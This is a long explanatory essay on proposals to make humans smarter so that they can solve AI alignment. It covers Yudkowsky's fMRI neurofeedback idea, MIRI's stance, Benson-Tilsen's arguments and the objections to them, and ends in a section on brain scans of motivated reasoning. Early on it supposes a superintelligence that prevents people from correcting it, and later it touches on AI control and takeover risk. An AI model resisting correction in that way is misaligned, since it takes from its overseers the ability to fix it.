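# Making humans smarter to solve AI alignment: brain training, fMRI and the limits of the idea

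## The proposal and where it came from

Human intelligence augmentation means improving people's ability to think, whether through training, drugs, genes, implants or a working copy of the brain on a computer. Some people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default see augmentation as the best way to prevent this. They want governments to halt the most powerful AI projects long enough for scientists to make some humans smarter or saner, and would leave the design of safe AI to those humans. The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research non-profit, in 2000 and has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years.

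In April 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky what a halt to AI development would be for, and whether a few years would be enough to learn how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky said they would not, and that he hoped instead for human intelligence enhancement. He thought a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on that. Patel then asked how much of humanity's chance of survival depended on enhancement. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but said that the world was mainly down to "Hail Mary passes", meaning desperate last attempts, and that enhancement was one of them.

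His first example was brain training. Perhaps researchers could put people in MRI scanners and use neurofeedback, a live display of a person's own brain activity, to teach them "to be a little saner, to not rationalize so much". A light might come on whenever somebody started with what they wanted to be true and worked backwards to premises that would support it. Another long shot was to train GPT-4-class chatbots to be consistently smart, nice and charitable, and release a billion of them on Twitter to spread sanity. He worried, though, that companies would find more profitable uses for them. He also mentioned uploading, in which scientists would slice and scan a brain, simulate it on a computer, and then upgrade the simulation or run it faster.

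The label "Hail Mary" implies a desperate attempt that will probably fail. In his previous answer, Yudkowsky had told Patel that he expected everyone to die. He came up with the MRI idea on the spot when asked for long shots, and cited no experiment in its favour. He thought that making people smarter had some chance of going right, while making an extremely smart AI had no realistic chance at that point. He considered uploads dangerous too, but without AI's "utter lethality". Since he already thinks MRI training will probably fail, a rebuttal has to show that something else has better odds or that the attempt itself does harm.

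### Alignment, IQ and sanity

He wants smarter people to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, even when it is more capable than they are. That last condition makes the problem difficult. Engineers usually learn from failure, as developers of today's chatbots do when they find a fault and retrain the model. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task, might prevent people from correcting it, and if its aims conflicted with human survival, nobody would be left to try again.

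Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (another name for augmentation), calls such problems "one-shot" in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). When trial and error would kill the experimenter, people have to rely on theory and foresight, and he thinks humanity is short of both. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *What I Think, If Not Why*, an early summary of his beliefs. He wrote that "a single misstep could be fatal" and that no amount of testing could guarantee that an AI had taken on the intended values. Many AI researchers doubt that the first serious failure would necessarily leave no chance to try again. If they are right, the case for augmentation is much less urgent.

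Discussions of "smarter" people usually use IQ points. An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to everyone else. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts that test scores correlate with outcomes such as lifetime income, but compares the differences that *g* captures to "millimetre height differences among a species of giants". On his scale, which starts at the amoeba, the village idiot and Einstein sit at almost the same point. So the hope is that a small gain in intelligence would let augmented humans design a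 superintelligence correctly, though nobody expects them to match one.

In his 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen sets the goal at many people who are seven standard deviations above the mean, which would correspond to an IQ of about 205. He estimates that one person in a billion naturally reaches six standard deviations and one in a trillion reaches seven. With some eight billion people alive, that implies perhaps eight people at the first level and most likely none at the second. No IQ test can measure such a score, since no comparison group contains such people. The figure is better read as a statement of ambition. Strong augmentation aims well beyond the ablest people now living, unlike methods that might add a few points.

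The MRI idea targets rationalization, not IQ. Yudkowsky, in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, describes rationalization as starting from the conclusion and then looking for a neutral-seeming line of reasoning that leads there. In this debate, "sanity" means noticing when one is doing this. A clever person can rationalize as readily as anyone, and may be better at making the result convincing. Benson-Tilsen grants that very smart people can distort their own thinking until they believe false things.

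Wisdom, meaning judgement about what to aim for and when to hold back, is different again. In *We have to Upgrade* (March 2023), the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued that humans have no good future unless they become superintelligent too, but added that he did not want "super powerful humans without an increase in wisdom". Benson-Tilsen replies to such worries that judgement and wisdom are themselves hard mental tasks, so more brainpower ought to improve them. That is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody has yet met such people. Trials of intelligence gains may not settle the question either, since a trial that finds a gain of five IQ points has not measured whether the participants fool themselves any less.

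### From Vinge to Bostrom

The idea of amplifying humans as an alternative to AI goes back at least to 1993, when the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and used the term loosely enough to include a person with a PhD and a good workstation, who he thought could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He considered this approach much easier than pure AI because a human brain already contains the solutions to the hardest problems.

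Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that fought for millions of years. He thought it useless to outlaw AI because a ban would only give the advantage to whoever ignored it, whereas Yudkowsky's plan requires AI development to halt.

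Yudkowsky considered making humans smarter early on and put the idea aside. In a comment on his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader quoted a message Yudkowsky had written on 9 December 2002. In it, he said he would like to see organizations pursue human enhancement, and would gladly give his ideas to anyone with at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal problems with the FDA, the US drug regulator. But he thought nobody was taking enough notice for that to happen, and meanwhile Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, "goes on ticking". He gave this as the reason MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute *for Artificial Intelligence*. The reader joked that Yudkowsky must have since reconsidered and made his blog on clear thinking the enhancement project, but another reader remembered him denying it.

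In the 2008 chapter he was open to enhancement but unconvinced. He thought it would make "Friendly AI", his term at the time for aligned AI, easier to build, but he saw no particular reason to think enhancement safer or easier than Friendly AI. He expected AI to come first, and doubted that humanity could reverse the order if AI was naturally the simpler technology. *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), a blog's repost of a passage from the chapter, contains part of his reasoning about uploads. A faithful simulation of a brain has to reproduce every biological accident that affects its thinking, so it needs far more computing power than the brain has. Hardware good enough for uploads would therefore be more than good enough for AI. He did not claim strong confidence either way, and wrote that he "may switch jobs" if somebody found a technique that was easier and safer than AI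 and powerful enough to matter.

His tone was harsher by January 2009, when he argued in an essay that each part of the brain evolved to work with all the other parts exactly as they are, so an apparent upgrade may simply break something. He gave the examples of psychosis, which a slight chemical imbalance may be enough to cause, and Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which the frontal lobes keep their size while much of the rest of the brain shrinks. People with Williams syndrome talk early and fluently and love company, but may never learn basic arithmetic. He thought anyone who proposed to augment humans instead of building AI was entering "a desperate race against madness". He suggested that failed upgrades could even be worse than failed AI, because a malfunctioning AI would mostly just kill people, while botched upgrades might leave them under insane gods. In 2023 he ranked AI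 as the greater danger.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, came closest to the later proposal in those years. In July 2011 he argued that building a safe superintelligence must take some minimum level of intelligence, and so must building an unsafe one. He thought humans were at best barely smart enough to build the unsafe kind, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if the two thresholds were the same. He therefore suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people on the level of the mathematician John von Neumann (which he put at an IQ of 180 or more), and trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up and could do the research. Dai offered this as an intuition and asked readers for theirs, but it included the later proposal's main elements twelve years before the Patel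 interview: halting AI work, producing smarter humans and handing the problem to them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its most systematic treatment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes from an online reading group, records his definition of a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of, and Bostrom described five routes to it: AI, whole brain emulation (his term for uploading), improvements to biological brains, brain–computer interfaces, and networks or organizations of people. According to the group's next notes, *SRG 4*, he thought emulation and biological enhancement were likely to succeed eventually through many small advances, while the path to AI was harder to see and might involve a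 sudden jump. He added that the choice of route could matter a great deal even if all of them led to similar abilities. Describing these possibilities did not commit him to a halt.

### Yudkowsky's reversal and MIRI's position

Between the 2000s and 2023, Yudkowsky's view of enhancement changed less than his view of whether unenhanced humans could solve alignment. He wanted somebody to fund enhancement research as early as 2002. But at the end of his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he still thought "mere fallible humans" could possibly succeed at Friendly AI, and MIRI spent most of the following decade trying. In December 2020 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky could see no way out through hard work alone. He has since written that he no longer expects this civilization to reach alignment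 even with thirty to fifty years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. Augmentation, he wrote, would have to come first.

These reasons all concern alignment and the people working on it, not breakthroughs in neuroscience or genetics. Augmentation moved up his list because he dropped the options above it, which matters when weighing the evidence for particular methods. Dai had argued for making humans smarter when MIRI preferred to build safe AI directly, but he was not entirely pleased by the change of position. He recalled thinking in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and he now suspected it was overconfident about how hard the problem was.

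Yudkowsky named some research directions in 2023, in reply to a question from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on Twitter. One was to collect the genomes of geniuses and look for variants that might have a large effect. Another, related to the MRI idea but more drastic, was to disable the brain circuitry behind rationalization. He also listed uploading people and modifying the uploads, and linking several people's brains. He left out ordinary genetic engineering of children because, as he had told Patel, he did not think there would be time for it.

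MIRI as an organization has endorsed the goal of human enhancement but has not taken up the work. In early 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that MIRI would probably now put policy and communications before research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He said Yudkowsky and Soares both held that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability and should pursue enhancement first, for instance by uploading. Soares also thought regulators would find it easier to recognize success in enhancing humans than to judge when work on AI could safely resume. Others at MIRI had "different levels of hope" about the plan. A reader asked whether MIRI would support exploratory research on enhancement and was told that it would more likely encourage others to do it.

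Yudkowsky has continued to argue for human augmentation, for example in The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella. In 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website has a page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, that invites biologists, investors and policymakers to get in touch. The page acknowledges that the team lacks expertise in the relevant biotechnology, and claims only that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be able to solve alignment on the first critical try. Its reading list has one general overview, seven works on genetic changes to embryos or reproductive cells, one on gene editing in adults, one on brain–computer interfaces for adults, and none on neurofeedback. LessWrong's index of posts on *Intelligence Amplification* also leans towards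 genetics. Its highest-scoring entry is "How to Make Superbabies" (February 2025), followed by a December 2023 post on gene editing in adults.

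## The argument for smarter humans, and the objections to it

MIRI explains why it favours augmentation in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It does not number its steps, but the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment is solvable in principle, but the best researchers now alive are nowhere near solving it.
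2. Those researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right.
3. People somewhat smarter than the ablest now alive could solve the problem, and would know whether they had.
4. Such people would keep ordinary human motives.
5. Humanity should therefore enhance people first and leave the building of superintelligence to them.

MIRI regards augmentation as the most promising of several options for the period after a halt, but admits that the plan may not work and tells readers who dislike it that they can still help to shut down frontier AI. It prefers making people smarter to having AI do the research because it thinks an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous.

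### Whether alignment is beyond today's researchers

The evidence that alignment is too hard for present-day humans is indirect. Researchers have made little progress, and MIRI takes the popularity of handing the work to AI as a sign that researchers don't feel able to do it themselves. MIRI also points out that nothing guarantees humans can solve the problems they face, but this doesn't show that alignment is beyond them.

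In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's interview with Faggella, one reader argued that alignment research may have lacked time and money more than talent. He expected alignment to be about as hard as machine learning or physics, and pointed out that the field was only a few years old and had a small budget. Others answered that engineers can measure an AI's capability and improve on it, whereas in alignment, as in philosophy, it is often unclear whether anyone is making progress. One of them also doubted that theorists could get far without data from more advanced AI. He compared them to the physicists who expected the Large Hadron Collider to find evidence of supersymmetry, which it didn't. This doubt also weakens the case for augmentation, since smarter theorists would lack the same data.

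Slow progress in a small, young field fits either explanation. The obvious test would be to fund the field generously for a decade and see what it produced, but Yudkowsky does not trust today's institutions to recognize real progress. So the claim that researchers lack the ability depends heavily on the claim that they cannot judge their own results.

MIRI supports that second claim with the history of alchemy. For centuries, alchemists fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold. Believing this ought to feel different from knowing how to do it, as nuclear physicists now do, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Modern scientists also cling to pet theories until experiments force them to give them up, and some never do. Usually this does little harm, because most mistaken theories cannot wipe out humanity.

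The same history can support the opposite conclusion, because alchemy gave way to chemistry without any change in the human brain. Chemists learned to weigh things carefully, built better instruments and published their results for others to check. A chemist of ordinary talent now understands chemistry better than the greatest alchemist did. MIRI would answer that this took centuries of failed attempts, which alignment does not allow. The analogy therefore persuades only readers who already accept that humanity gets one try. Another LessWrong reader asked why people could not correct overconfidence, if that is the main problem, by changing how research organizations work and what their members believe.

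MIRI cites Einstein as evidence that a human can avoid these failures. He worked out general relativity from a few hints in the evidence, long before anyone put clocks on satellites and saw them drift as the theory predicts. MIRI suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalizing and correct their own flaws in dozens of ways. They would still make mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident, even in a new field.

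Einstein's example doesn't guarantee this. He could be right on very little evidence, but he also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that came to nothing. MIRI itself says that his kind of genius is rare even among the brightest people, which suggests that it takes more than raw intelligence.

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) raises a broader doubt. He observes that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves, and smarter people are not clearly more coherent. This is an observation, not a measurement, but psychologists who have measured particular biases have also found that clever people rationalize. The argument assumes that self-knowledge rises along with problem-solving ability somewhere above the range anyone has observed, and of its four premises, this one has the least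 evidence.

### How much smarter

Yudkowsky defines the level of intelligence needed by how people would behave. He wants people who no longer expect something to work when it sometimes doesn't. When a researcher asked him how such people would solve alignment, he answered that any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder". MIRI speaks of "one or two steps" without defining a step. Only Benson-Tilsen gives a number, which is seven standard deviations.

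One can estimate how rare such a person would be by assuming that intelligence follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and reading off the share of people above a given level.

| SDs above the mean | IQ | Share of people at or above it | Expected number among 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
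| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

Benson-Tilsen rounds the share of people at least seven SDs above the mean to one in a trillion. Each extra SD increases rarity by a larger factor than the one before. Going from five to six makes a person about 290 times rarer, and going from six to seven about 770 times rarer. The world's population would have to be roughly a hundred times larger before we would expect one person to reach seven naturally.

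These figures are uncertain because nobody knows whether the bell curve holds at such high scores, and a small error in the average greatly changes the estimated number of people who reach them. Test makers set the average of 100 using people in rich, healthy countries. If the true world average is 90, the estimated number of people above 145 falls from about 11 million to about 1 million.

The choice of seven SDs is also more a judgement than a calculation. Benson-Tilsen believes that getting safely through the creation of advanced AI will mean solving philosophical problems that the present population could not solve in the few decades available. Seven SDs is roughly the upper limit of the present population, but it does not follow that seven is enough or that six is too few. He argues against going higher because any change to the process that creates humans carries risks, and a bigger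 change than necessary would add to them without benefit. He regards IQ as a very imperfect but usable proxy for problem-solving ability. His target is close to MIRI's of one or two steps beyond von Neumann, which would be an IQ between 195 and 210 if von Neumann's was about 180, as Dai supposed, and a step means one SD.

Even that may be far too little. A LessWrong user doubted that a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000, any more than somebody at 80 could control somebody at 200. An IQ of 2,000 has no literal meaning, but the objection doesn't depend on the number. The usual reply is that if the designers built an AI that had the right goals, nobody would need to outwit or control it. MIRI says much the same, and adds that the researchers would not have to become superintelligences themselves. This answers the objection as stated, but the designers would still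 have to be right about what they had built before they switched it on. The same user also worried that people with an IQ of 200 might believe they had solved alignment and be mistaken.

### Strong or weak augmentation

Benson-Tilsen calls a method weak if it adds less than one SD and strong if it adds more than 2.5. He prefers strong methods for two main reasons. First, he believes that the benefits to the world rise steeply with intelligence, so that taking someone from 130 to 160 does far more good than taking someone from 100 to 130, though he marks this claim "citation needed". Second, he thinks weak methods only seem easier, because the hard part is finding any change that truly raises general intelligence, and whoever finds one can probably push it further.

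He illustrates the first reason with some arithmetic. Suppose a tenth of the population, chosen at random, uses a method that adds half an SD. Users who started at 152.5 reach 160, so IQs of 160 and above become about seven times as common among users. Across the whole population, they become only 0.9 + 0.1 × 7.3, or about 1.6, times as common. Now suppose one person in a hundred uses a method that adds three SDs. Anyone who started at 115 or above, as about one person in six does, reaches at least 160. People at that level become about 5,000 times as common among users and about 50 times as common overall. Very roughly, a weak method needs a hundred times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect on the number of people at the top.

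Weak methods have practical faults too. Many of them improve something narrower than intelligence, such as alertness, or make up for a deficit like poor sleep. Their effects tend not to add up, since adding a second stimulant to the first soon does harm. Small effects are also hard to prove, because they vary between people and because practice alone raises scores on intelligence tests. In his overview, Benson-Tilsen calls drugs, brain training and better sleep "weaksauce". He considers neurofeedback, the method Yudkowsky suggested to Patel, a better bet than similar ideas but probably weak as well.

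The result of the calculation depends on the choice to count only people with IQs above 160. In March 2026 Benson-Tilsen argued for augmentation in *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. One reader suggested that the world may need people to carry out existing ideas more than it needs new ideas, in which case raising average IQ would matter more. Another wrote that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen replied that the world needs both new ideas and people to carry them out. He said the lead work deserved high priority if the figure was right, but that the same lead can be removed only once.

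He acknowledges another advantage of weak methods for adults. The people working on augmentation could use the first small gains themselves, whereas changing embryos helps nobody until the children grow up. A weak method that clearly worked would also attract money and interest to the stronger ones. The case for small gains is good for general welfare but poor for the alignment plan, because the plan depends on people who can do what no one alive can do, and a few extra IQ points for everybody would not produce them.

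### Whether more intelligence makes the world safer

Benson-Tilsen also makes a more general argument for augmentation in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He calls it a three-line proof, though he admits that it isn't really one. He argues that making people less smart would not reduce the risk of extinction, and that it is implausible that the present level of intelligence is the best one, so making people smarter would probably reduce the risk.

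He is borrowing from Bostrom and Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspected that much opposition to cognitive enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, though chance alone should have given about half the students the gift they liked less. To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes must believe the current value is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few values are local optima, so that person has to explain why this one should be.

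One possible defence of our current level of intelligence is that natural selection would already have made us smarter if that were good for us. Bostrom and Ord answer that the world has changed. A bigger brain needs more food, which used to be scarce, and makes birth more dangerous, but farming and caesarean sections have eased both problems. Evolution also selects for leaving descendants, which is different from living well. In any case, natural selection has not had time to adapt humans to the risks of building AI, so this defence has little force here.

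But the test has a weakness when the question is AI risk. It applies only to people who think that lowering intelligence would be bad, and somebody can consistently believe that lowering it would reduce AI risk. Dai thought humans were barely smart enough to build an unsafe superintelligence. If so, a slightly duller humanity might never build one, and would be safer from AI, though worse off in other ways. People who believe that risk rises with intelligence are not showing a bias towards the status quo, so the test doesn't apply to them.

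The test also doesn't fit changes as large as strong augmentation requires. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Seven SDs is about as wide a range as anyone has proposed. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed. The test is still a serious challenge to critics of a modest rise in everyone's intelligence, but it is little help in judging a proposal for a few thousand people with IQs of 205.

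Benson-Tilsen next argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear fuel melt down than to draw useful power from it. In the same way, he says, an AI that kills everyone is easier to build than one that does good, so an increase in ideas should help the good outcome more. But nobody has built either kind of superintelligence yet. If the dangerous kind still needs some hard ideas, smarter people will find those too, and they may find them first.

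He adds that only people who want a safe result have to succeed on the first try, since those who don't mind causing harm can keep experimenting until something works. That seems right, but the lack of feedback that makes theory necessary also makes theories hard to check, so intelligence helps only if it brings the self-knowledge that MIRI hopes for.

Two more of his arguments concern the people who build AI. He thinks there would be less reason to gamble on AI to cure diseases if millions of geniuses were already doing so. This underestimates the attraction of AI. As one critic put it, companies build it because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and to arrive sooner than a generation of brilliant children. He also argues that smarter heads of AI labs would grasp the danger sooner, just as a person who is used to exponential growth becomes alarmed early in a pandemic.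 If many obviously smarter people also said that the work was too dangerous, ordinary researchers would find it harder to continue.

A reader tested this last idea against people alive today. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet said that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to do anything about the risks of AI. Ten years ago one could have said that they had never thought about it, but now, he concluded, it looks as though the ability to see what matters has little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question. He still expected augmentation to be valuable, but said that the point also raised the value of improving other traits, for instance through good parenting. The reader's inference assumes that the danger is real and that clever people ought to see it. Somebody who doubts the danger could take the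 inaction of the same people as evidence for that doubt.

### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

The most direct objection is that more clever people would mean more people working on AI, which would bring the danger closer. Benson-Tilsen made the best case he could for this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the sequel to his list of benefits. He says he does not believe many of the points as stated, though some give him pause. He assumes that anyone could have the enhancement, because he considers restricting it to people of good character impractical and unethical.

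He distinguishes "Red" AI research, which uses huge data centres to scale up methods that already work, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. He guesses that Red research is more likely to set off the final runaway at any given moment, but that Blue research does more to bring it about in the long run. Extra intelligence would speed up Blue research the most, because it is held back by a lack of hard ideas. Red research would get less direct help, but it has the money and prestige to recruit the new geniuses. Regulation would gain least, because campaigners mainly need time and patience to explain the danger to politicians, who need time to take it in.

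Alignment might also gain less from extra brainpower than AI development does. A developer can try many ideas at once, quickly see which work, and combine the successes. Alignment researchers have few experiments that bear on the real problem, and most of their advances rule something out. Each newcomer has to learn why earlier approaches failed before doing anything useful, which makes the work harder to divide. Alignment also depends heavily on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which Benson-Tilsen thinks are less closely tied to IQ than technical skill is.

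Speeding up alignment and AI development equally would not help. If dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away, doubling the speed of both makes them 10 and 20 years away, so dangerous AI still comes first, and sooner. Augmentation improves the odds only if it speeds up alignment more than AI development, and Benson-Tilsen's own list gives several reasons to fear the reverse. But he says alignment benefits most from having more extremely smart people, while AI development can also use people who are only somewhat smart. That is perhaps the best argument for strong augmentation over weak, because small gains for millions of people could make matters worse.

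He had already replied in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. If society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, he argues, that is itself a serious and hard problem, and solving it may take more intelligence. He gives the same answer to critics who say that the world needs wisdom or better social norms instead. He has a point each time, but the same answer could be given to any objection, so it cannot show that augmentation would do more good than harm. He also questions the sincerity of critics who believe that society turns intelligence to bad ends but don't spend their time trying to fix that. Their sincerity has no bearing on whether they are right.

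MIRI's better answer is that nobody should run the plan alongside AI development. It says in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that augmented researchers probably couldn't solve alignment quickly in an arms race, and that a large number of them might need years or decades. The plan therefore begins with a halt to AI development. This removes much of the objection, but only if the halt also covers research that needs no data centre. Inspectors can find a large computing site by its demand for power and chips. A few brilliant people with ordinary computers and new ideas would be much harder to detect, and augmentation would produce more such people.

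### Motives, value drift and power

MIRI's claim that humans come "pre-aligned" sets augmentation apart from every plan involving AI. MIRI means that even the smartest people have the same basic social feelings as everyone else, and that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions. They would only have to become able enough to design a truly aligned superintelligence, without having to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger than their own.

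How reassuring this is depends on where human kindness comes from. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* traces several traits that people take for granted, including kindness and deference, to an inborn desire for approval. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that a related drive, the desire for status in one's own culture, is also strong. Evolution instilled it remarkably well, though it did badly at making people want as many descendants as possible, as contraception shows. These drives hold society together because most people need the good opinion of others who are roughly their equals. Somebody far cleverer than everyone else might care less for that opinion, or might find easier ways to get it. A person with an IQ of 205 and a strong drive for status would therefore be recognizably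 human but not necessarily safe.

Another worry is that enhancement itself would change what people care about, which is called value drift. Benson-Tilsen considers this danger much greater for brain emulation than for other methods. The brain's deep structures, which play a large part in what people value, are more varied than its outer layers and so harder to model. Engineers would fill the gaps in the simulation with whatever seemed to work, and the resulting mind might think well but care about the wrong things. Other methods instead start from a working human brain and change part of it.

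Even if people's values stayed the same, they could also cause trouble if abilities outgrew them. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. The result would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. A reader of *New cause area* argued that "unaligned" superintelligent humans might be even more dangerous than AI, because tribal feeling and deep-seated biases drive human behaviour. He suggested that a charity could offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept a moral enhancement, such as greater compassion, but admitted it was unclear who would decide what counts as a moral improvement.

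Any group of people faces principal–agent problems, in which those hired to do a job pursue their own ends. MIRI grants that these problems matter far more when the job is to create superintelligence, and it considers fear of a power grab entirely reasonable. It expects the problems to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. It claims only that this would be less hopeless than aligning a machine nobody understands, not that it would be easy.

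Those conditions are hard to meet. An organization can choose adults with a long record of generosity, but it can't choose embryos that way, and most of the reading MIRI recommends on enhancement concerns embryos and reproductive cells. Selection also conflicts with open access. MIRI wants the enhanced researchers to be visibly altruistic from the start, while Benson-Tilsen thinks fairness and practicality both require making the technology available to everyone. Open access reduces the danger that a small elite will seize power, but it also means nobody can ensure that only altruistic people become geniuses.

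Another objection is that enhanced people might mistreat ordinary people. Another reader of *New cause area* said that whenever one group has considered another genetically inferior, discrimination and atrocities have followed. If Bulgaria adopted enhancement and Romania banned it, he expected Bulgarians to look down on Romanians and behave accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would differ so much among themselves, and overlap so much with everyone else, that no clear line would separate the groups, but he admitted that he had not investigated this risk. His answer is plausible for modest gains, but children seven SDs above the mean would not overlap with the rest of the population.

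The last objection is that MIRI's reasoning about AI also counts against smarter humans. Yudkowsky distrusts AI partly because nobody can look inside a modern system and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with a human brain either. One critic argued that anyone terrified of machines smarter than people should be just as uneasy about humans with an IQ above 300 and the usual animal instincts. Another said that Yudkowsky had reinvented a worse version of OpenAI's plan to leave alignment to smarter successors. Engineers can restrict and monitor an AI in ways that no one would accept for a human being, and they have stronger incentives to do so.

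Yudkowsky's defenders reply that good behaviour has different causes in AIs and humans. Companies have trained chatbots to produce text that people approve of, and the machinery that produces it may have nothing to do with caring about anyone. When a human acts kindly, concern for others is usually part of the cause, and a modest change to the brain should leave that concern in place. People also have long experience of judging one another's character. These differences justify more trust in a slightly enhanced human than in an equally able AI that nobody understands. But that trust rests on likeness to people we already know, so it weakens with every SD added. At seven SDs there is nobody to compare with, so trust would have to depend largely on the conditions MIRI attaches, especially slow enhancement.

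## Using fMRI feedback to train people out of rationalizing

Yudkowsky's brief remark about MRI scanners describes something researchers could try to build. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through slow changes in blood oxygen. In fMRI neurofeedback, a computer analyses the scans as they arrive and shows the person in the scanner the result, often as a disc that grows as their brain activity gets closer to a target. Many people learn by trial and error to make the disc grow.

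To use fMRI feedback against rationalization, researchers would have to make people rationalize in a scanner, with independent proof of when they did it. They could then train a program to recognize the brain activity that goes with rationalizing, and switch on a light whenever that activity appeared. They would also need a comparison group that gets fake feedback, called a sham control, to separate the effect of the light from practice and expectation. Finally, they would have to test the trainees' reasoning weeks later, outside the scanner. Researchers have taken most of these steps with pain, attention and the liking of faces. Nobody seems to have published a detector for rationalization, probably because independent proof is hard to get.

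### Knowing when someone is rationalizing

The psychologist Drew Westen and his colleagues came closest in a 2006 study. They scanned 30 committed partisans, half Democrats and half Republicans, before the 2004 US presidential election. The participants read statements in which George W. Bush, John Kerry or a politically neutral figure seemed to contradict himself, and rated how serious the contradiction was. They then read a partial excuse and rated the contradiction again. Partisans readily saw the other candidate's contradictions and played down their own candidate's.

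*Motivated explanation*, a review of research on how motives affect reasoning, summarizes the scan results. The posterior cingulate and the precuneus, two neighbouring regions towards the back of the brain, responded to any conflict between a politician's words and actions, whatever his party. When people wanted to explain their own leader's behaviour favourably, activity also rose in two regions near the front, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral anterior cingulate, which are involved in both emotion and reasoning. According to the review, few other studies have directly measured how the brain reasons under different motives.

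Westen's ratings are good evidence of bias in the group. If Democrats excuse Kerry and condemn Bush while Republicans do the opposite, they cannot all be judging fairly. But the ratings do not identify who was rationalizing, or when. A Democrat who thought Kerry's contradiction was minor might have been making excuses for him or might have known the background. To train a program to detect rationalization, researchers need individually labeled examples. A later study, *Neural Predictors of Changes in Party Closeness after Exposure to Corruption Messages* (2021), has a similar limitation. It looked for brain activity linked to changes in how close people felt to their party after seeing advertisements about its corruption, but someone can stay loyal to a corrupt party without reasoning badly.

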